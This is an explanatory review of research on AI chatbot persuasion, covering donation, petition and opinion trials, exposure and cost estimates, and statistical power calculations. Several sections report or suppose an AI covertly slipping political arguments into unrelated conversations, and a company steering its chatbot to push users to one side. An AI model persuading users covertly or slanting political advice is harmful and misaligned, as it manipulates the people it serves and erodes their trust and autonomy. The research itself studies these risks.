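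Participants rated the AI higher on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the team asked about, although its instructions covered only one, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The model may have used a wide range of techniques, or people who enjoyed a conversation may have given their partner high marks for everything.

The result applies to typed conversation, where canvassers who normally work face to face can't use their voice or facial expressions and are much slower. In one of the paper's opinion trials, a model limited to the message length and typing speed of elite debaters did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The donation trial didn't include a slowed-down model, so it can't show how much of the 11p came from producing more text in the same time.

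The comparison with canvassers also complicates the finding that effects on opinions fail to predict effects on actions. In a separate trial on policy opinions, AI outperformed canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points, so AI did better than canvassers on both opinions and actions. This is compatible with the petition trials, because a large gap between persuaders may appear in both outcomes even if effects on opinions are poor predictors of the small differences in actions between good chatbot prompts.

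### Climate letters that many participants did not open

AI messages don't always lead to more action than the messages they are compared with. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,000 American parents to read about two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. The control group read a factual report. A second group read letters GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a person living in 2050, and a third read letters that appeared to come from their own child, with the child's name and location. At the end, participants could keep a $0.50 bonus or donate it to a tree-planting charity.

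The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 but did not detectably change support for climate policy or donations. In the control group, 46.4% donated, compared with 50.0% after the stranger's letters and 50.6% after the child's. The 95% confidence interval for the child's letters runs from 2 points below the control group to 10 points above it, so a useful effect remains possible. The control group read about the same two futures, so the trial tested whether a letter works better than a report, not whether writing about climate change works at all.

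The sample is a bigger problem. After attention checks and filters for bots and duplicates, 2,422 people remained. Participants could choose which of the two futures to open, and the main analysis kept only the 1,654 who opened both. Powdthavee and colleagues had registered this rule in advance, but people made that choice after assignment, and the share who opened both differed greatly between arms. If the 2,422 were split evenly, about 807 per arm, those shares were as follows.

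| Arm | Opened both futures | Approximate share of the arm | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual report | 660 | 82% | 46.4% |
| Letters from a stranger | 514 | 64% | 50.0% |
| Letters from one's child | 480 | 59% | 50.6% |

Many people apparently read one letter and skipped the other. Parents who read both may have cared more about the climate than those who stopped after one, and more parents stopped reading the letters than the report.

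Suppose 40% of the people in each arm who did not open both futures donated. Donation rates across everyone assigned would be 45.2% for the report and 46.3% for the child's letters, and the apparent gain would shrink from 4 points to 1. If the people who stopped reading were the more generous ones, excluding them would have hidden part of a real gain. Analyzing all 2,422 people would make it unnecessary to guess how many of them donated, but would still leave out anyone who failed a check after the message.

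### What participants were paid to do

The petition and fundraising trials show that a chatbot can get people who have agreed to talk to it to sign real petitions and give away small sums, but these people were paid to talk. Prolific participants in both trials earned about £12 an hour, so a seven-minute conversation about a petition cost roughly £1.40. One extra signature takes about eight conversations (£11) if the chatbot raises signing by 12.8 percentage points, or five (£7) if it raises signing by 19.7 points. In the fundraising trial, a typical conversation lasted ten minutes, so the team paid about £2 for each extra 17p that went to Save the Children.

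Panel members are paid to listen, but a campaign would need people to start the conversation unprompted and stay in it. The chatbot might have a larger or smaller effect on those people than on panel members. They could be supporters who need only a nudge, the group in which the petition trials found most of the extra signatures, or they could be people who would have signed anyway, in which case the chatbot would add nothing.

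The actions were also small and immediate. Hackenburg and colleagues name vaccination, news consumption and dieting as behaviours that may respond differently. Even for petitions, a campaign wants more than a signature in a survey. The organisations now have the signers' email addresses, so a future trial could count how many in each arm unsubscribe, open a later message or donate again when nobody is paying them.

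## Studies in which people are free to avoid the message

Panel members who sign a petition after talking to a chatbot have already started the conversation, which campaigns find hardest to arrange. In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this division to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and argue that existing research has concentrated on the second step.

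Across a whole population, the two steps multiply:

average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

This is the CACE formula rearranged. A paid panel mainly measures the effect on people who read the message, because it keeps the share who read it high. If 75% of panel members read an appeal that moves its readers by 10 points, the measured effect is 7.5 points. If 1% of the public reads the same appeal, public opinion moves by 0.1 points.

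Tappin, one of the researchers behind the British chatbot studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that research has paid too little attention to exposure. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose a typical video persuades 1% of its 10,000 viewers, or 100 people. A video three times as persuasive would persuade 300 people in an audience of the same size, while a typical video with a million viewers would persuade 10,000.

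A general rise in persuasiveness could be harmful even if exposure accounts for most of the differences in impact between messages. If AI made every message twice as persuasive, the total effect would double, and exposure would matter just as much to those differences as before. Calculating the total effect by multiplying exposure by the effect per recipient also treats the effect per recipient as fixed, but people who are hard to reach may also be hard to persuade.

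### Chatbots and campaign ads in 2024 and 2025

Chen and colleagues measured both steps in a December 2024 experiment that assigned 5,198 people from Prolific to one of four groups. Two groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot introduced itself to one group as an AI and to the other as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. A third group watched a three-minute video of a real teacher making the same case, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video.

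The table shows effects on a five-point scale that averages three questions about immigrants and college costs. It combines the two chatbot groups, because the chatbot was equally persuasive under either identity.

| Group | Effect immediately (standard error) | Effect after five weeks (standard error) | Missing after five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.36 (0.03) | 0.21 (0.03) | 34.7% |
| Teacher's video | 0.35 (0.03) | 0.20 (0.04) | 36.0% |
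| Placebo video | – | – | 32.1% |

The later effects come from the 3,412 people who returned. The placebo group lost fewer people than the group that watched the teacher, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. If everyone who did not return had gone back to their original opinion, the chatbot's effect on all participants after five weeks would be about 0.13.

The estimates are intention-to-treat effects with very high exposure, because this placebo, unlike Nickerson's, did not show who in the comparison group would have talked to a chatbot.

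A second experiment, in March 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. The chatbot and the ads won over almost the same share of people, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points and a standard error of 1 percentage point. The ads did slightly better on the five-point scale. The analysis included 10,417 people across the two experiments.

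That tie applies to the models of 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models with 19,145 people and found that they outperformed campaign ads. By June 2026, a model was also outperforming professional canvassers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Now that AI is better at getting people to accept the messages they receive, whether people receive them at all matters more to any forecast of its influence.

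Chen and colleagues also criticised how AI companies measured acceptance at the time. OpenAI classed persuasion as a medium risk for its o1 model mainly because of how persuasive raters found its messages, but such impressions rarely match how much a message changes opinions. Anthropic's 2024 evaluation did compare opinions before and after people read an argument. But repeat participants were much more common among those who read arguments by humans, and the analysis compared human and AI arguments across different claims instead of within each claim. If the AI arguments people read were more often about claims on which opinions shift easily, they would have looked more persuasive than they were.

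### The cost of starting a conversation

To estimate the cost of getting people to receive the immigration chatbot's messages, Chen and colleagues tried to recruit users through ads on Meta's platforms. The first ads, which offered no payment, reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people (0.4% of those reached) wrote anything to the chatbot.

A second set of ads offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. In 59% of the conversations the user wrote nothing, so the chatbot sent only an opening line, which contained no argument.

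Chen and colleagues then divided the cost of each conversation by an assumed lasting effect of 5 percentage points. They compared the result with unskippable YouTube ads at $50 per 1,000 views. For the ads, they assumed that 1% of the effect in the survey would carry over to real life, which gives 0.05 points. The last column of the table uses 14% instead for every row.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded, as published | Cost if 14% of every effect survives |
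|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid Meta ads | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| YouTube ads | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |

The published comparison of $48–$74 with $100 therefore depends almost entirely on how much the survey effect shrinks. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the team surveyed, and the median was 14%. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. They acknowledge that this may overstate its effect, since the Prolific participants engaged with the chatbot more than the people who came from Meta did.

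One reason to reduce the chatbot's effect less than the ads' is that someone who answers a chatbot on Meta has already chosen to pay attention, while a viewer may look away from an ad. But even with no reduction for the chatbot, the ads are cheaper if they keep slightly more than 2% of their survey effect.

The 5-point figure is also approximate. Chen and colleagues describe it as the effect on the tuition question, but their appendix gives about 7 points for that question, and 5 is close to the average across all three questions. Using 7 would lower all the costs by a similar proportion. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their answer about a policy, but not necessarily their vote.

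Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary ads are much easier to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to change 5,500 opinions. Showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and change 57,000 opinions, if the response rate held. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and change 21,000 opinions. Per person reached, the Meta and YouTube effects are nearly equal, at 0.044 and 0.05 percentage points. Ordinary ads have a large advantage only if the reduction is less severe. At 14%, the same month on YouTube would change 294,000 opinions.

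### An eight-week field experiment

The company behind a chatbot could reach people without recruiting them for a political conversation, by slipping arguments into conversations they started for other reasons. Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a custom-built chatbot and 3,160 participants.

Kalla randomly assigned people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third also used the unmodified version, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

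| Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation changed attitudes roughly 11 times as much as the covert arguments did, and the ratio was higher on the policy question. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

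If the arms were equal in size and everyone answered at the end, each arm had about 1,053 people. The standard error of a difference between two arms would then be about 0.044 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval for the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could narrow this interval considerably, while dropout over the eight weeks would widen it. Even the upper end, 0.12, is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

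### Low exposure or weaker persuasion

The covert chatbot's total effect of 0.034 could be small because few people raised the policy, or because its arguments had little influence on those who did. If the chatbot had no influence on people who never mentioned the policy, dividing 0.034 by the share of people who mentioned it gives the average effect on that group.

| Share who raised the policy | Effect on those people | Relative to the open conversation |
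|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.9 times |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.4 times |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.2 times |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.1 times |

If about one participant in ten brought up the policy, covert arguments were as persuasive as open ones, and differences in exposure explain nearly the whole gap. If almost everyone brought it up, covert arguments were far weaker. Dividing the average effect by the exposure rate also magnifies sampling error. At 10% exposure, the rough confidence interval for the effect on participants who raised the policy would run from −0.5 to 1.2, so the covert arguments could have had no effect or been far more persuasive than the open conversation.

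If low exposure explains the finding, it applies only to subjects that people seldom discuss with a chatbot, and a chatbot that argued about something its users mention every day might persuade them much more. The finding would be reassuring about a wider range of topics if the explanation is that the arguments were weak.

Researchers can separate the explanations without selection bias by recording when each participant first mentions the policy. The covert and unmodified chatbots behave identically until then, so the participants who mention it should be comparable across the two arms. As with ghost ads, only the first mention is safe to use, because a covert argument can prolong or end the discussion and so affect later mentions.

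Covert arguments might well be weaker per exposure. A user who mentions a tax while asking for help with a budget wants to finish the budget, and may read one sentence of argument instead of the several paragraphs in the open conversation. Timing may also contribute, because the open conversation came at the end, while the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the effect on the immigration scale fell by more than 40% in five weeks.

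Being open about the intent to persuade is unlikely to have made the single conversation more persuasive. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories, and telling participants that it would try to persuade them did not detectably change the result. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning, about 1.8 points less than without it. The 95% interval for that difference ran from a fall 6.1 points smaller to one 2.5 points larger, so the warning could still have cut the effect by half.

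In the British disclosure trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, showing people the chatbot's instructions did weaken persuasion. But the researchers had deliberately chosen issues on which chatbots had been highly persuasive in earlier research, so there was more persuasion for disclosure to remove. Neither study suggests that secrecy weakens an argument, so the open conversation's larger effect is more plausibly due to its length and focus.

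### People who agree to talk to an AI

Low exposure would matter less if people who avoid chatbots responded like those who talk to them. Reviewers raised doubts about this when *Nature* was considering the election experiments by Rand and colleagues, which it published in 2025. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* had more than 2,000 Americans talk to an AI that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and about 500 people discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The published paper also covers elections in Canada and Poland. According to the first reviewer's summary, the conversations about candidates shifted preferences by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

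This reviewer objected that participants knew they would be talking to an AI. People who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than voters in a real campaign, who are distracted or cynical. The reviewer also noted that Rand and colleagues had acknowledged that it is hard to get people to opt in. Because people opted in before they were randomly assigned, this self-selection limits whom the result describes but does not bias the comparison.

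Another reviewer asked about people who quit partway through a conversation, since those who continue may be more receptive to language models. These people quit after assignment, so losing them is the more serious concern for the estimate itself.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further, suggesting that people who volunteer for such studies do not hold their beliefs very strongly. Evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least for ordinary disagreement. On all three issues, the effects on the five-point scale were larger among participants who had opposed the chatbot's position beforehand than among all participants, for example 0.55 compared with 0.48 on immigration. Some of these opponents may still have held their views loosely.

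People's opinions of political chatbots could also keep them from starting a conversation with one. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) showed descriptions of campaign outreach to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. The descriptions randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people judged outreach by AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom of opinion than outreach by a human, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. They reacted similarly to outreach meant to persuade rather than inform.

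Jungherr and Rauchfleisch read this as a possible limit on exposure. But willingness to take part is the only one of their six outcomes for which they report no penalty for AI in either country. People may dislike the idea of campaign chatbots and still answer one. The participants were also judging an imagined encounter, and it is even easier to ignore a real message than to say in a survey that one would ignore it.

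### Chatbots in the 2026 campaign

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the US midterm elections in November 2026, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli cites this report for one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

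A reply rate this low can reduce an effect measured in a panel to a small fraction of its size. In the second petition trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. If 1.7% of voters replied and all of them reacted like the panel members, signing among everyone contacted would rise by 0.3 points, or one extra signature for every 300 people. A campaign might be happy with that, because sending a text costs little, but it would struggle to detect the effect in an election result.

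For the same reason, Tadepalli's broader evidence from the midterms is of little use for judging persuasiveness. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Many things can cause a polling error of that size, and an effect of a few tenths of a point would be too small to detect beside it. Most of the spending also went to ads, which are not conversational.

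The foreign influence operations that Tadepalli describes are better evidence about exposure. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These messages didn't reach much of an audience, so we can't tell from them how persuasive they would have been if they had.

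Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, concludes that, in general, getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University, likewise told Smithsonian Magazine that getting people to engage with these chatbots at all would be very hard outside experiments.

### When people ask for advice

Simon and Porter both consider persuaders who must find an audience, but people also bring their own questions to chatbots. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* ("AI, tell me who to vote for"), writes that millions of French people consult a chatbot every day for work, practical matters or their private lives, as an election campaign approaches. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote receives the message without any campaign paying to reach them, and may trust it more than an unsolicited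 text.

There is some evidence that people will talk politics with an AI for longer than they must. Participants in the British opinion studies usually kept talking well after they had earned their fee, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as a sign that the conversations engaged them. Participants may also have continued because they thought the researchers expected it. The Meta users who said nothing even when offered $1 are a counterexample, though they were answering an ad and had no question of their own.

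Wide use could make even Kalla's small effect important. If a chatbot had 50 million voters among its users, a shift of 1 percentage point would be 500,000 people. But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed, so it pushed some people towards the policy and others away. A company that wanted to help one side would push everyone in the same direction. If half its users already agreed and did not move, the net shift would be half a point, or 250,000 people. That could still decide a close election, though the rough confidence interval also includes zero.

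Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them and form relationships with them. Eight weeks of use in Kalla's experiment produced no large effect of this kind. But if the policy rarely came up, the chatbot had few chances to use any trust it had gained. A company could instruct its chatbot to bring up the subject, which would increase exposure but make the persuasion easier to notice.

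The most direct test would randomise the answers people receive when they ask a chatbot for political advice, and follow everyone who asked. Because people would ask before being assigned an answer, the comparison would be sound, and it would measure the effect on people who seek advice rather than on those paid to hear it. The experiment would need the cooperation of a company with many users. Those users would also have to consent to slanted answers, so the people who agreed might again differ from everyone else who asks.

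## Calculating how many participants a small effect needs

In Kalla's field experiment, one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of covert arguments moved them by 0.034. A trial with a few hundred people would almost certainly detect the first effect but miss the second. A team can calculate how many participants it needs before it recruits anyone.

### The formula for two groups

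Suppose each arm has n people, and σ is the standard deviation of their answers. The standard error of the difference between the arms is σ√(2/n). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates from repeated trials scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point must sit at 1.96, so the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If d is the effect divided by σ, then

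d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d² people per arm.

Detecting an effect of 0.36 takes 15.7 / 0.1296, or about 120 people per arm. Detecting an effect of 0.034 takes about 13,600 per arm. The second effect is about 11 times smaller, but the sample has to be 112 times larger because the formula divides by the square of the effect. The formula uses 21 instead of 15.7 for 90% power.

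The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It equals √(15.7/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of people in each arm who answer the outcome question. A trial with 1,000 such people per arm can therefore detect an effect of 0.125 standard deviations. A team that expects to lose a third of its participants before a follow-up survey needs to recruit 1.5 times as many.

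For an action such as signing a petition, the variance follows from the signing rates, p₁ in the control arm and p₂ in the message arm:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, a team needs 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) / 0.0001, or about 14,750 people per arm. Detecting a one-point rise from 50% takes about 39,000 per arm, because yes-or-no answers vary most when half the people say yes.

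### When some people never see the message

If a share c of participants sees the message and the rest are unaffected, the required sample is multiplied by 1/c², as in the calculations for bots. With 75% exposure, the study needs 1.78 times as many people, so the 120 per arm becomes about 215.

At low exposure, the required sample becomes impractically large. If 1.7% of voters reply to a campaign's chatbot, as in the campaign that Tadepalli described, and the conversation moves those who reply by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect on everyone contacted is 0.006 standard deviations. Detecting that effect would take about 420,000 people per arm. With a placebo conversation, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1/c instead of 1/c², to about 7,100 contacted voters per arm.

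### Comparing two AI messages

Most developers and campaigns want to know which of two prompts or models persuades better. This takes far more people than showing that either one works, because the difference between two good messages is usually a small part of their effect. Suppose one message moves people by 0.36 standard deviations and another by 0.45, a quarter more. Detecting the difference of 0.09 takes about 1,900 people per arm, compared with about 120 per arm to show that the first message works against a control group. If the second message is only a tenth better, the comparison takes about 12,000 per arm.

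The conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts* detected a reduction in belief but left small differences between versions of the AI uncertain. A version that could present facts and counterarguments, but had no stated aim to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 15.3. Its estimated difference from the standard version was 0.55 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 4.9. Another version, told to be as brief as possible while still persuading, used about half as many words and lowered belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the standard one, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.9.

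Intervals of this width correspond to a standard error of about 2.2 points. To detect a true difference of 2 points with 80% power, the standard error would have to be 2 / 2.80, or 0.71 points. That would take nine or ten times as many people in each arm.

### Measuring opinion before and after

Much of the variation in people's final answers comes from opinions they held before the trial. The team can remove that part by asking the outcome question at the start and adjusting for the answer. If the first and final answers have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r², and the required sample size shrinks in the same proportion.

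| Correlation between first and final answers | Variance that remains | People per arm for d = 0.36 | People per arm for d = 0.034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first measurement | 100% | 121 | 13,600 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 91 | 10,200 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 62 | 6,900 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 23 | 2,600 |

Subtracting the first answer from the final one is a cruder method. It leaves 2(1 − r) of the variance, where r is the correlation between the two answers, so it doesn't reduce the variance when r is 0.5 and increases it when r is lower. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand analysed the change in each person's answer but also adjusted for the first answer. This gives the same estimate as analysing the final answer with the same adjustment, so they lost no precision.

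Researchers long avoided asking the same question before and after a treatment because people might stick to their first answer or guess the study's purpose. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared this design with asking only afterwards in six studies. Asking both times tended to give the same results with much better precision, and they encouraged researchers to do so.

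Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They ran six well-known experiments on 13,163 Americans from three panels and randomly varied whether each person answered the question once or twice. Asking twice shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), but it also cut the standard error roughly in half.

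That trade is usually worth making, but the averages overstate its benefit for persuasion trials. Three of the six experiments showed every participant both versions of a question, which gains more precision than comparing separate groups. In the other three, which resemble a persuasion trial, the median effect shrank by 25% and the median standard error by 41%. The required sample is then (0.59 / 0.75)², or 62%, of what it would be without the first question. A team that ignored the smaller effect would calculate 35% and recruit too few people.

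Jordan and colleagues also simulated a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations in a trial with about 400 people. Asking only afterwards gave the right answer on average but detected the effect in only 52% of simulations (its power). Asking twice raised the power to 89%. Its average estimate was too low, at 0.16, but its individual estimates were typically closer to 0.20. With about 1,600 people, the two designs were equally close to 0.20. A very large trial that has to establish the exact size of an effect may therefore do better without the first question. The version of the study published in 2026, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends asking twice in "many" applications, where the 2025 draft had "most".

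It is unclear why the effects shrink. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage. The effects shrank mostly among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, which suggests that they remembered their first answer and tried to be consistent. But participants reported this after the treatment, and the treatment made mistakes more common (33.9%, against 29.3% in the control group), so Jordan and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive.

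### Other ways to gain precision

People sign a given petition only once, so researchers can't take a baseline measurement of signing before showing the message. They can adjust for things that predict signing, such as support for the petition or how many petitions the person signed last year, but this helps only modestly. If these predictors together have a correlation of 0.3 with signing, adjusting for them reduces the variance by 9%, and the required sample falls from 14,750 people per arm to about 13,400.

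Blocking uses the same information earlier. The team groups people with similar first answers and randomises within each group, which splits supporters and opponents evenly between the arms. *Block randomization*, a guide from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, notes that the outcome measured beforehand is often the best single thing to block on. In a trial with thousands of people, chance already balances the arms well, so blocking adds little if the analysis adjusts for the first answer. Blocking is more useful in small trials, and the appendix to *Improving precision through design and analysis in experiments with noncompliance* shows that it can also recover some of the precision lost when few people take the treatment.

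Both methods require questions before assignment, and longer surveys can lead participants to drop out. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* (Diaz and Rossiter, 2026) points out that the promised gains assume an unchanged sample size. If the first measurement and the outcome have a correlation of 0.7, asking the first question would have to shrink the sample by about half to cancel the benefit. Dropout is therefore a greater worry when the first measurement predicts the outcome poorly.

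A team can also measure an effect more precisely with the same number of participants by asking several questions about one issue and averaging the answers. Orchinik and Rand averaged five in their first experiment. If each pair of five questions has a correlation of 0.5, their average has 60% of the variance of a single question. The gain is smaller when the questions are nearly identical, and including a question that the message doesn't affect would shrink the measured effect.

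Using several issues per person reduces the number of participants needed further, because the same person can have a persuasive conversation about one issue and a neutral one about another, in random order. The risk is carryover, where the first conversation changes how people react to the second. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 4 points in the first round, but people who had the neutral chat first are bored by the second round, so the measured effect there is only 3 points. Averaging the two rounds then gives 3.5 points instead of 4.

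Many researchers test for carryover and average the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this test usually has less power than the test of the treatment effect itself. In one of Clifford and colleagues' studies, which used a three-point scale, the first round alone could detect an effect of 0.20 points, but the carryover test could detect only a gap of 0.34 points or more between the rounds. If the true gap were 0.19, the researchers' 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect 43% of the time.

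Liu and Zhang still favour the design because carryover rarely seems large enough to produce a spurious effect. In eight papers with significant results, the estimated gap averaged 35% of the treatment effect, while the gap needed to make the results insignificant averaged 117%. They advise researchers to use knowledge of the subject to argue that carryover is small, and to report how much carryover would overturn the conclusion. The first round is still a valid experiment on its own.

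### What happens when a trial is too small

Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected more than 16,000 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 articles. Under generous assumptions, the median analysis had about 10% power to detect the consensus effects reported in the literature, and only about one test in ten had at least 80%. An experiment with 10% power would need about 19 times as many participants to reach 80%. These figures cover quantitative political science as a whole, and power varied a lot across research areas. Most of the political science methods specialists whom Arel-Bundock and colleagues surveyed greatly overestimated the field's statistical power.

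Low power can hide real effects and also make significant results from small studies misleading. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two errors in these results. The estimate may be far too large (a magnitude error) or point in the wrong direction (a sign error).

If we simulated 10,000 trials of an appeal that raises petition signing from 10% to 11%, with 500 people in each arm, the standard error would be 1.94 percentage points, so only estimates above 3.8 points or below −3.8 would be significant. About 9,190 of the trials would show no significant effect. About 740 would show a significant increase of at least 3.8 times the true effect, and about 70 would show a significant decrease.

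| People per arm | Power | Average size of significant estimates (true effect: 1 point) | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 4.6 points | 8% |
| 3,000 | 24% | 2.0 points | 0.3% |
| 14,750 | 80% | 1.1 points | Practically none |

The exaggeration arises even though no researcher in this example has done anything wrong, because only estimates that chance has inflated can pass the significance threshold. It enters the published record if journals and researchers prefer significant results. It disappears if researchers report the estimate from every trial and readers average all 10,000.

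### Choosing the effect to plan for

All these calculations start from an effect size that the team doesn't know. Many teams take it from a pilot study, but pilot estimates are unreliable. If a pilot with 50 people per arm gives an estimate of 0.40 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.79. A team that plans for 0.40 will recruit 98 people per arm, which gives the main trial 29% power if the true effect is 0.20. Teams also tend to continue after encouraging pilots and give up after disappointing ones, so the estimates they plan with are too high on average. Ingo Rohlfing, discussing a paper that draws a bleak conclusion from this kind of uncertainty, accepts that the uncertainty is a problem but argues for refining power analysis instead of dismissing it.

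Averaging published studies reduces noise, but the average effect may not match the effect in any particular trial. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. A team would need about 39,000 people per arm to detect a difference of 0.02, and about 1,900 per arm to detect 0.09, the top of the interval.

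Neither figure is a safe guide, because the studies differ so much. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between results comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The 12 comparisons include propaganda articles, vaccination messages, live debates and a quiz, with models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two measured how effective people thought a message was instead of whether it changed their opinion. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so it doesn't cover later work. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear advantage for AI over professional canvassers.

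Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation with a statistical model of the setting. In political conversations, it estimates that GPT-4 is more persuasive than humans by 0.22, which would take about 320 people per arm to detect, and that Claude 3 models are less persuasive than humans by about 0.02. But the model estimates six parameters from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. It also estimates that GPT-4 is more persuasive by 0.44 in conversations about health, a setting that none of the studies tested.

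One small study in the collection, which compared GPT-4 with human debaters, had a strikingly high estimate. It came from 300 people, in the condition where persuaders had personal information about their opponents. Hölbling and colleagues think this personalisation probably explains the result. The estimate may also be exaggerated, since a trial with 150 people per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more.

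It is better to start from the smallest effect that would change somebody's decision. In the petition trials, a conversation cost about £1.40 in participants' pay. If an organisation values a signature at £20, a conversation is worthwhile if it raises signing by at least 7 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 15% to 22% takes about 480 people per arm. The trial may well miss a smaller effect, but the organisation would not have found that effect worth paying for.

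When messages are cheap, this approach can require more people than any online panel has. If the organisation can send an AI-written text for 1p, an increase of 0.05 points covers the cost, but detecting it would take about 8 million people per arm. A team can instead plan for precision, by deciding how narrow the confidence interval must be to be useful. For a margin of 0.05 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, a trial needs about 3,100 people per arm, whatever the true effect is. Andrew Gelman (2017) recommends giving up power as a measure of a study's strength, because relying on it means treating statistical significance as the goal of research.

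## What a null result can show

A trial planned for precision is useful even if it finds no significant effect, because a narrow confidence interval rules out effects large enough to matter, while a wide one rules out very little.

Suppose two teams each test an AI-written appeal and measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Both estimate that the appeal moved opinion by 0.5 points, and neither result is significant. Team A's 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 7 points, and team B's from −0.5 to 1.5.

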